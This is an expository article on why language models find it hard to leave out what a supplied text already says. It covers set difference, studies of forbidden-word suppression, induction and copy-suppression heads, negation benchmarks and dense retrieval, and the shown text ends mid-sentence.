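# Why language models struggle to say only what has not already been said

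## What "only what is not already said" asks for

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its users steer it with a prompt, which holds an instruction and often some material to work on. An exclusion constraint is an instruction to leave something out of the answer, such as a word, a subject, or everything that some text in the prompt already covers. People use the last kind when they ask for a second round of review comments, or for an update aimed at readers who saw yesterday's story. It is much harder to follow than "don't mention X", mostly because of the nature of the request itself.

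Suppose a notice reads, "The bridge closes on 3 May. Repairs take six weeks. Buses will be diverted through Mill Road." This notice is the supplied text, the material in the prompt whose content the answer must not repeat. The user wants only facts about the closure that the notice does not already give. Here are five candidates.

1. The closure begins in early May.
2. The bridge reopens in mid-June.
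3. Buses will use Mill Road and run every 20 minutes.
4. Repairs will cost 2 million pounds.
5. Cyclists may still cross.

Candidate 1 is a vaguer paraphrase of the original, since anyone who knows the date knows that it falls in early May. No single sentence of the notice states Candidate 2, but it follows from the first two together, because six weeks from 3 May is 14 June. This assumes that work starts when the bridge closes and that the bridge opens when work ends, which most readers would assume without noticing. Both candidates are covered, which here means that the supplied text states them or that they follow from one or more of its sentences.

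Candidate 3 is awkward because the route is in the notice but the timetable isn't. To judge it, a reader has to split it into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can each be new or already said on their own. Candidates 4 and 5 are new. The one about cyclists qualifies the notice's first sentence, but the notice doesn't cover it, and a reader might well have assumed the opposite.

### Three ways to say what is excluded

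The excluded set is everything a constraint rules out. How much work is left for whoever has to comply depends on how the prompt specifies that set.

The simplest way to specify what a model must leave out is to name a word. One test instruction in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) is "Do not use the word 'the' in your response." The prompt includes everything the model must leave out, and a line of code can check whether the response contains it.

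A prompt can also exclude a topic or category by name. *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, lists "inverse constraints" that narrow the answer by exclusion. Its example is avoiding political topics. Such a prompt names the excluded set but doesn't list its members. Someone has to decide whether a sentence about a school's budget is political, but the label stays fixed while they decide.

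A prompt can also point to a body of material and exclude whatever is in it. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) quotes a real prompt that asks for a learning plan and rules out "languages that I have already used". The instruction doesn't name those languages, which have to be found in whatever the user has disclosed about past projects. In the bridge example, the excluded material is the facts in the notice, which can be repeated in any wording.

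This last request has a compact form. Let A be the set of relevant facts and S the set of facts that the supplied text covers. The user is asking for the set difference, written A \ S, which contains the members of A that are not in S:

$$A \setminus S = \{\, f \in A : f \notin S \,\}$$

The five candidates contain six atomic facts: the start of the closure, the reopening, the bus route, the bus timetable, the cost and the rule for cyclists. If those six are all of A, then the first three belong to S, and the right answer is the other three. Shared words don't show which facts have already been said, because an answer about the timetable has to mention buses, and "buses" is in the notice.

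S is also much bigger than the notice. It includes the facts that the bridge is closed on 4 May, that it is closed on 5 May, and that there is a bridge. Nobody could write out all of S, but one can test whether a given fact belongs to it.

Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, separate this operation from ordinary negation. "Movies that do not feature Tom Hanks" sets up an opposition between films that feature him and films that don't, and the unwanted films lack the property the user asked for. "Movies with Tom Hanks besides Forrest Gump" is a subtraction. *Forrest Gump* meets every positive condition in that query and is wrong only because the user excluded it. Similarly, the fact that repairs take six weeks is true, relevant and something a helpful answer about the closure would normally include. Only a comparison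 with the notice shows that including it is a mistake.

Research on search engines also treats "A but not B" queries as set differences. *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (2025) reports that, for one class of search models, subtracting B's representation from A's was ineffective, while ignoring "not B" altogether worked particularly well. Ignoring it should work whenever B removes only a few items from A. It would work poorly for the bridge, since half of the relevant facts are already in the notice.

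### One witness, or the whole text

To show that a candidate is covered, a reader only needs to find a sentence, or a few sentences, from which it follows. Once they have found "closes on 3 May", they know candidate 1 is covered and don't need to read the rest of the notice.

To show that a candidate is new, the reader needs the whole notice. The cost of the repairs might be in any sentence, or it might follow from two of them, such as a weekly rate in one and the duration in another. Three sentences form seven possible groups, counting single sentences, and thirty sentences form more than a billion. The reader doesn't have to check each group separately, because a fact that does not follow from the whole text cannot follow from any part of it. But the reader does have to consider all the sentences together, because without the second sentence of the notice, the reopening date would look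 new.

This asymmetry also appears in systems where many machines each hold part of the data. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, compare two tasks. In the first, a machine looks for deadlocks, which are loops of transactions that each wait for the next. It can report a loop as soon as it finds one, because no later message will make the loop go away. In the second, a machine frees memory by deleting objects that nothing refers to. It cannot safely delete an object until it has heard "everything there is to hear", because a single reference reported late could show that the object was still in use.

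Hellerstein and Alvaro call the first task monotonic because more input can only add to the output. The second is non-monotonic because more input can force the machine to retract an answer. Among the operations of relational algebra, the standard toolkit for combining database tables, they identify set difference as the only non-monotonic one. Their theorem is about networks, where machines wait for messages, whereas a model can have the full notice in its prompt. The distinction still applies, because a point found to be covered stays covered however much more is read, but any unread sentence could show that a point isn't new after all.

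### What a correct answer requires

The request breaks down into six logical requirements that any correct answer has to satisfy, whoever or whatever writes it. They don't describe how a language model computes its answer, and a model might meet several at once or in no recognisable order.

1. Read the negation. The instruction has to register as an exclusion. Otherwise the notice looks like material to summarise, which is what a text in a prompt is usually for. Benchmarks of negation test this step.
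2. Work out S, including what follows from sentences in combination. If S shrinks to the three literal sentences, the mid-June reopening slips through.
3. Produce candidates. A fact that never comes up cannot appear in the answer, so a writer who doesn't think of cyclists will leave them out however careful the later checks are.
4. Compare each candidate with S, at the level of atomic facts. This is the core of novelty detection, the retrieval task of keeping only sentences or documents that add something to those already seen.
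5. Hold back the covered candidates. Recognising a repetition and refraining from it are separate achievements, for people as well.
6. Stop when nothing new is left. Sometimes A \ S is empty, and then the correct answer is that there is nothing to add.

*KnowSim* (2026) includes an assistant prompt that forbids restating earlier replies and requires a model with nothing new to add to say so openly and offer another direction. Few prompts include this instruction. Without permission to say it has nothing new, a request for "more" pushes a model towards filler, and the easiest filler is what the text already contains.

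These steps can produce two kinds of mistake. One is over-inclusion, where the answer contains something it shouldn't, such as the Mill Road diversion. The other is omission, as when a writer drops the 20-minute timetable because it appeared in the same sentence as the diversion. A cautious writer can reduce over-inclusion by cutting everything doubtful, but will then omit more that belongs. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake because they need more comparisons. If each comparison had a 5% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, an answer that needed twenty comparisons would contain no errors only about 36% of the time.

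### How common such instructions are

Exclusions are common in the prompts that developers write into software. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates, which are reusable prompts with slots for changing input, from a collection of open-source GitHub applications that runs to 10 January 2024. Constraints appeared in 35.7% of the templates. Exclusions made up 46.0% of those constraints, inclusions 35.6% and word counts 10.5%. A language model, Llama 3 70B, labelled the templates, and human reviewers found that its precision in identifying their components, including constraints, averaged 86%.

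Mao and colleagues sorted the exclusions into five clusters, and only one dealt with redundancy, with examples such as "do not generate redundant information". The others included instructions not to make up answers or wrap code in explanations. Simpler exclusions like these can work very well. In a small test with 15 filled-in templates, the same researchers asked for output in JSON, a structured data format, and added an instruction to provide no other text. A model can follow that instruction without knowing what any other text contains, and the share of clean outputs rose from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 70B and from about 87% to 100% for GPT-4o.

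A newer and larger collection gives lower figures. Basmov and colleagues gathered about 57,600 prompts from GitHub code and found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of them. But negative instructions were only 7% of all instructions, and only 0.5% of the negative ones expressed the prompt's main task. Different definitions explain part of the gap between the studies. Basmov and colleagues count format and style requirements as constraints, so negative instructions make up about a fifth of the constraints, whereas the earlier study put format and style in a separate category. They also found many incomplete prompts in the raw collection that the earlier study drew on, although that study filtered it heavily before counting.

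Coding agents, which use a language model to change software with some independence, also get prohibitions. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found prohibitions in 77.8% of the instruction sets that popular GitHub projects write for these agents, and they made up an average of 15.8% of a project's directives. The evidence is less clear for people using chat. In *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) sorted the constraints in 7,523 real requests by type. "Include / Avoid" was one of the two most common types, but it combines demands to include something with demands to leave something out.

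None of these figures covers only requests to leave out what a supplied text already says. The clusters suggest that such requests are a minority of exclusion requests. Counts based on negative wording will also miss some of them, because "add only what is new" and "what else?" contain no negation.

### The parts of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation. After "Repairs will cost", the token for "2" might get a high probability and the token for "bus" a tiny one.

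Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the standard description: each layer adds two updates to the running vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

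$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Lowering one token's logit by 1 divides its odds by about 2.7. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so an instruction in the prompt can make a word very unlikely without removing it from the options. Because the updates add up, researchers can also measure how much each component contributes directly to the logit of a particular token, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

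Attention is the important part of the architecture for exclusion constraints. The instruction "leave out what the notice covers" and the notice itself both influence the next prediction through attention. The architecture has no separate place for material to avoid, so the model must learn in training to count the notice against a candidate instead of in its favour.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. They then refine it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, based on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, an automatic check. An automatic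 check for a banned word is easy to write, but a check for "not already said" has to decide whether each statement in an answer is already covered, which is the hard part of the original task.

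## Holding back a word the prompt has named

When an exclusion constraint names a single word, the model only has to read the "not" and hold the word back, without comparing any facts. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often one model succeeds at this and what differs inside it when it fails.

### How often the word gets through

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious one-word answer. The answers include the last word of "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ...", the chemical symbol for gold, and what scissors do to paper. Each prompt had a plain version and one with an added instruction not to use the expected word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, gave 16 answers to each prompt that included this instruction, 40,000 in total. The sampler picked tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, excluding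 the least likely ones.

The plain version shows how strongly the model leans towards the word before anyone forbids it. Rana calls this semantic pressure, written P0, and it is the probability that the word X comes first in the answer to the plain prompt c:

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} P(s \mid c)\; P(\text{the word ends here} \mid c, s)$$

S(X) contains the spellings of the word, with different capitalisation and with or without a leading space. If a spelling takes several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The last factor is the probability that the next token doesn't start with a letter or a digit, which keeps "cutlery" from counting as "cut". An answer has only one first word, so the sum never exceeds 1. The same calculation on the forbidding prompt gives P1. The suppression is P0 − P1, the amount by which the instruction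 lowered the word's probability.

Rana then fitted a curve that predicts the share of answers containing the forbidden word:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This gives σ(−2.95) = 1/(1 + 19.1), or about 5%, at P0 = 0, and σ(−0.19) = 1/(1 + 1.21), or about 45%, at P0 = 1. The observed rates were 5% in the lowest fifth of the pressure scale and 44% in the highest.

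| Semantic pressure P0 | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | Curve at the middle of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

The curve shows averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it. The table still shows that the instruction works, since without it the model would have given the word at least 80% of the time in the top band. But it works worst where the word is most natural. The top band holds 36% of the prompts and produced about 70% of the violations. This matters in practice because people seldom forbid a word that was unlikely to be used.

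### What differs inside the model

High pressure alone doesn't determine whether the model fails. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word. In the top band, where P0 was between 0.8 and 1, 438 prompts failed and 465 succeeded. The average suppression was 0.90 in the successes and 0.19 in the failures, so the instruction must have cut the word's average probability to 0.10 or less in the successes and left it between 0.61 and 0.81 in the failures.

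Part of this gap follows arithmetically from how failure is defined. A prompt counts as a failure when the forbidden word is the most likely output, which usually requires a high P1. When P0 is close to 1 and P1 is high, the difference between them has to be small. Rana acknowledges this, and comparing prompts at equal pressure doesn't remove the problem. It is more informative to look at where in the model the two groups diverge.

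Rana studied this with the logit lens, which converts the running vector after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, the forbidden word gains noticeable probability only in the late layers, and successful and failed attempts to avoid it separate in layers 22 to 27.

Rana also split the word's final logit into the contributions of individual components. In the late layers, the feed-forward networks raise the forbidden word's logit with or without the instruction. In the last few layers, attention lowers it when the instruction is present. For high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward network in layer 27 added 9.7 to the logit in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention in that layer subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Together, these differences make the logit about 3.2 higher in failures,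 mostly because of the feed-forward network. That multiplies the word's odds by roughly 24 against another word whose logit stays the same.

On the plain prompts, successes and failures had nearly identical contributions. So something differed in how the model processed the instruction, and the failures weren't simply the prompts whose answers were harder to suppress. The feed-forward networks may not be the source of this difference. They work on a vector that attention in earlier layers has already changed, so their weaker push toward the answer in successes may itself be an effect of the instruction.

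A correlation between a layer's contribution and failure doesn't show that the layer causes the failure, so Rana also used activation patching. Rana ran the forbidding prompt, replaced the running vector at the final position after one chosen layer with the one from the plain prompt, and then ran the remaining layers. If the forbidden word becomes more probable, the original vector was helping to suppress it. Rana did this on 250 prompts, 50 from each pressure band, with equal numbers of successes and failures.

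Swapping the vector after any layer up to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers can still read the instruction from other positions. In successes, the swap raised the probability by at most 0.07 through layer 25, then by 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. The 0.38 increase is weak evidence, since no layers remain after layer 27 and the swap just reproduces the plain prompt's prediction. The jump from at most 0.07 to 0.24 is more informative, because the last two layers apparently restored most of the suppression when they ran after the swap.

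In failures, the swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so on these prompts the instruction had backfired, making the forbidden word more likely than it was in the plain version. The sample may overstate how often this happens, because it weights every pressure band equally, while failures at low pressure are rare in the full set. Backfiring is most likely in those failures, since an improbable word can hardly become the top answer unless something raises its probability. Swapping only a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention at that position accounts for the instruction's effect.

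### The pink elephant

A popular explanation for this is that naming a word makes the model say it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. The idea comes from psychology, where the standard example is a white bear and the usual account is that people have to keep the thought in mind to check that they are avoiding it. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) applied the idea to large image-generating models and showed that the effect could be used to attack their content policies.

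For a forbidden word, the explanation predicts that P1 is higher than P0, meaning that the instruction raises the word's probability. Rana found such a rise in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. A rise is therefore a risk factor, but it doesn't account for most failures. In 40% of failures the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1 and the model still used the word, and in another 33% it lowered the probability by less or left it unchanged. The model also complied on about 240 of the roughly 410 prompts where the instruction raised the probability, since there were three times as many successes as failures overall.

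An attention-based version of this explanation, in which the model fails when it attends more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the "do not", has less support. That pattern appeared in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes.

The first version of Rana's paper made this mistake. It classed 87.5% of violations as "priming failures" based on the attention pattern, without checking how often the pattern appeared when the model complied. It also had errors in the pressure measure and the patching code, and its prompts weren't in the model's chat format. Rana reran everything for the revised version, and all the results above come from that version. The 87.5% figure is still widely repeated, and a mirror of the *Semantic Gravity Wells* code repository lists it among the key findings.

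Comparing P0 with P1 cannot separate the effect of mentioning the word from the effect of prohibiting it, because the forbidding prompt does both. The mention could raise the word's probability while the prohibition lowers it by more, and the net effect would look like suppression alone. Separating the two effects requires a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe a scene, such as the Arctic, with no further instruction, with a request to include a concept, such as a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention it. They trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the model's internal vectors. Detection scores were generally highest when the prompt requested the concept, lower when the prompt forbade it, and far lower when the prompt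 didn't mention it. The scores followed the same order in a smaller test with Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, where the prompt forbade the concept by describing it without naming it. A forbidden concept therefore stays active inside the model, but less so than a requested one, whereas the strong form of the white bear effect predicts that it would be more active.

They also report that the forbidden concept appeared in none of the answers when the prompt ruled it out, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention it. However, they excluded answers that named the concept from the analysis of forbidding prompts, so the zero may partly reflect that exclusion. The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to the neutral prompt were, which is consistent with the concept still having some influence.

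Larger models provide some evidence too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models were told to write a sentence unrelated to a given word while thinking, or not thinking, about that word. The word left a weaker internal trace when the models were told not to think about it than when they were told to, and in Claude Opus 4.1 the trace fell to baseline by the final layer.

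Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reach the opposite conclusion. They gave nine open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, an instruction not to mention a word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They report a rebound in the forbidden word's probability, strongest when the filler was about the same topic and nearly absent in GPT-OSS-20B. But their baseline, the same kind of prompt with the longest filler, also contains the instruction. A positive score therefore shows that the word is more probable soon after the prompt mentions it than long after, which would also be expected if a recent mention raised the probability of any word, forbidden or not.

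Nobody appears to have repeated Rana's pressure measurements on a larger or newer model, so the exact curve may well be specific to the model Rana tested. The nearest parallel comes from code generation. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models met more than 99% of the constraints that matched their default coding habits, and it reports a gap of 9.3 percentage points for constraints that went against them. On simple compliance, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) records failures on forbidden letters in models as recent as GPT-5.5. *Don't Say It!* (2026) uses the word game Taboo to compare a ban in the prompt with blocking the forbidden words directly.

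### When the excluded thing is a whole text

One-word answers are also an unusual setting. A longer answer gives the model room to rephrase and avoid a word, but more chances to use it by mistake. The setting changes more when the prompt excludes everything that a supplied text already covers. The whole text is then the "mention", and the relevant effect is how much it raises the probability of its own content.

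One mechanism that leads models to repeat earlier text is well understood. Attention in each layer consists of several heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. The first head marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, the induction head, uses these marks to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat".

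In the bridge example, suppose an answer begins "Repairs take". An induction head can find "take" in the notice and promote "six". Once the answer contains "six", the same search promotes "weeks". Each copied token makes the next one easier to copy, so an answer that starts repeating the notice's wording tends to continue. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for the role of these heads in small models and mostly correlational evidence for large ones. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in its ordinary models. Its models with a dedicated copying component had far fewer and copied better.

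A word's presence in the prompt can also make a model more likely to produce it, even without a matching pattern. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a sentence or a single random word in front of a factual question. With "Promotion" in front of a question about the colour of mangoes, "Promotion" became a more probable answer. They call this contextual entrainment. Such words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the increase could be 10- to 100-fold, so most would remain unlikely. But the effect appeared in every model tested, including one trained to follow instructions.

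Repeating a word in the prompt makes a model much more likely to say it. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in the prompt raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition had a stronger effect on sentences that were more probable to begin with. This resembles semantic pressure, although the models had not been told to avoid the sentences. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in speech models, which said "purple" more often the more times researchers had inserted the word into a conversation.

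Those experiments mostly concern single words or deliberate repetition. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, come closer to a supplied text. They placed a sentence c in front of a question q about something else and measured how much more probable the whole sentence became as an answer, averaged over its tokens:

$$E = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|} \left[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

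Here |c| is the number of tokens in the sentence and c_{<i} is the tokens before the i-th. On opinion statements, E fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Even in the larger model, each token of the sentence became about 28 times as probable on (geometric) average. The model sees the earlier tokens of the sentence when it scores each new one, which gives induction heads something to match. E therefore reflects how readily a model continues a repetition more than how often it would start one. On factual statements, the increase was about as large in models trained to follow instructions as in their base models.

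In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this problem shrinks as models get larger. They found opposite trends in older model families with up to 13 billion parameters. Between the smallest and largest models of one family, the boost to a false answer in the prompt shrank from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. A supplied text is usually true and on topic, so the most relevant case is a related true statement. In that case, the boost to the statement's key word fell from 7.06 to 3.90 logits, which still multiplies the word's odds by about 49 against a word whose logit doesn't change.

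A model that avoids the notice's wording can still repeat its meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy in two separate ways. Token induction heads copy text piece by piece. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name, and models need them for tasks such as translating a list of words. When the researchers disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7B and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model produced a paraphrase. Llama-3-8B, with the same kind of heads disabled, turned a short loop of code into an equivalent one-line expression. These results suggest that an instruction could stop a model from quoting the notice without stopping it from restating the content.

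Transformers also have machinery that works against copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect to this mechanism. The head does this on ordinary text, with no instruction to avoid anything, because repeating an earlier word that seems likely is so often wrong.

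Models seem to learn to hold back a named word later than they learn to copy one. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed models through training with test sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Early in training, a model with 160 million parameters chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, while its general predictions kept improving. Attention heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppressed it did almost nothing. Giving the early models the fully trained version of that head recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement they would eventually make.

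Exclusion constraints may rely on these same suppressing heads, but no one has shown that. Such heads would also be imprecise for this purpose, because they act on tokens the model is about to repeat, and an answer about the bus timetable has to repeat "buses".

Applying Rana's results to a supplied text is also an inference. One could define the semantic pressure of a fact as the probability that an unconstrained answer would state it, in any wording. The facts in the notice would score high because a helpful answer would normally include them, and their presence in the prompt probably raises that probability further. If the relationship for single words also holds for facts, a model will most often repeat the points that matter most to the topic.

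*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) offers a hint that the problem carries over. It gave a model the answer to a question and told it to write out the reasoning without revealing that answer. The model avoided copying the answer, but the answer still influenced what it wrote. The paper explains this with the white bear effect, arguing that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanation.

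To keep a model from using a particular word, Rana advises not naming it, for instance by forbidding all cities instead of Paris. This advice is untested, and it would help only when naming the word made the model more likely to say it. It can't be used when the model must avoid repeating a supplied text, such as a notice, because the model needs the text to know what to leave out.

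## Reading "not", "avoid" and "except"

A model might include something it was told to leave out because it misread the instruction. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recalls a test in which Kassner and Schütze (2020) had early language models complete positive and negated versions of a sentence, such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". The models often failed to tell the two versions apart.

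*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises two larger tests from 2023. Truong and colleagues ran GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks and found that the models were often insensitive to negation. Larger models did no better and sometimes worse, unless developers had fine-tuned them to follow instructions. García-Ferrero and colleagues built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and concluded that models relied on superficial cues. Fine-tuning helped but didn't fully solve the problem. These results are now dated, because nearly every model in wide use has had instruction training.

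Newer models still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models repeat their original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" gains a "not". People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake. Other errors have more practical consequences. According to the same benchmark paper, an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% under a compound one.

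Negation can also have several defensible readings. For example, a rulebook might say that a permit is valid unless it is suspended, and suspended unless it is valid. Logicians have several systems for handling such loops, and these can lead to different conclusions. *Not What You Meant* (2026) reports that two frontier models used the same default when the prompt didn't specify a system. They gave a definite answer if the rules settled the question and otherwise said that the answer could not be determined. This suggests that the models were interpreting the rules consistently rather than misreading them at random.

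Ordinary prohibitions are easier to follow. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and memos, with up to 20 requirements per request. These could include using or avoiding certain keywords. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided banned keywords in 99.9% of answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 99.6%. They included required keywords less often, in 99.2% and 94.4% of answers. The five open models avoided banned keywords in 75% to 91% of answers, and four of them were better at including words than at avoiding them. A partial score of 0.5 counted as a pass, so some passing answers may have contained a banned word.

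### One requirement in ten wordings

Using a word and avoiding it are different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much harm the negative wording does. Zhan and colleagues changed only the wording of a task. They asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A demand for eight words can also be phrased as a ban on every other number, and the same answers satisfy both versions.

They wrote 100 short factual requests and collected three answers from each of thirteen models for every wording of each request. A program counted the words. Two Gemini models gave very short answers whatever the wording, so the main results cover the other eleven. The last column of the table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each result and the result for the positive wording in the same run (49.5% in one run and 49.2% in the other).

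| Instruction | Answers of the right length | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% | −12.2 |
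| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% | −15.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | −30.5 |

A negative word in an instruction isn't enough to lower the score. One "avoid" instruction lowered it by 20.5 points, but another lowered it by 2.6, which is within the margin of error. "Do not fail to" contains two negative elements and didn't lower the score at all.

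A second experiment showed that negation isn't necessary for a large drop either. With nine of the models, Zhan and colleagues compared the original positive instruction with two other positive ones and with the "avoid" form that had lowered the score by 20.5 points. The original scored 54.9%. A longer version, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", scored 48.2%, which is 6.7 points lower. A version that put the number last, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", scored 36.7%, which is 18.2 points lower than the original and only 2.9 points above the "avoid" form's 33.8%. The two new positive instructions differ in length by only one word, so length can't explain the 11.5-point gap between them.

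The order of the table suggests a possible cause. The top three instructions contain the phrase "exactly N words", the next four end in "N words" without "exactly", and the bottom three end in a bare number. The positive controls fit this pattern: the longer one keeps the phrase, and the one with the number last breaks it up. Perhaps models have seen "exactly eight words" much more often in training than "a word count different from eight". But the pattern comes from a dozen sentences that also differ in other ways, and Zhan and colleagues didn't vary each feature separately.

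The averages also hide large differences between models. In the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.7% with the original instruction and 83.0% with the "avoid" form, but only 35.7% with the positive form that put the number last. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% to 5.0% with the "avoid" form. Benchmarks that word the same instruction differently can therefore rank models differently. Under "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order swapped places.

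The odd phrasing of some instructions doesn't explain the drops in score, at least judging by how people read them. Five people judged whether the instructions required exactly N words. All five always said yes for both the original and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models scored 12.2 points lower with the second.

The effect reversed when the requirement was to return only JSON with specified fields. Six models complied in 13.1% of answers under the positive wording and 20.6% under an "avoid" wording. That result depends heavily on GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. DeepSeek Chat fell from 70.7% to 62.3%, and the other four stayed near zero. This is weak evidence that "avoid" generally helps with JSON, but it counts against any rule that "avoid" always hurts.

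### Why a search for "X but not Y" finds Y

Search systems make the clearest errors with exclusions, and the reason is easier to see. Many of them use a dense retriever, a language model that turns each text into one vector, called an embedding. Developers train it so that texts on the same subject get similar vectors. The system computes the document vectors in advance, computes a vector for each query as it arrives, and ranks documents by similarity. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the document vector d:

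$$s(d,q) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Suppose a user wants a film starring Paul Walker other than *Noel*. Imagine that embeddings have only two dimensions, one for Walker and one for *Noel*, rather than the usual hundreds or thousands. Walker's biography is at (1, 0), and the page about *Noel*, which lists him in the cast, is at (0.6, 0.8). If the query's embedding reflects only what the query mentions, it is at (1, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 to the *Noel* page and 0.71 to the biography, so the page about the excluded film ranks first because the user named the film.

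A query vector of (1, −1) would give −0.14 and 0.71 instead. A single vector can therefore express an exclusion, but the retriever has to learn to reverse the direction of whatever follows "other than". Most training data for search includes few examples that teach this.

Similar documents create another difficulty. If all vectors have length 1, the difference between two documents' scores can't be larger than the distance between their vectors:

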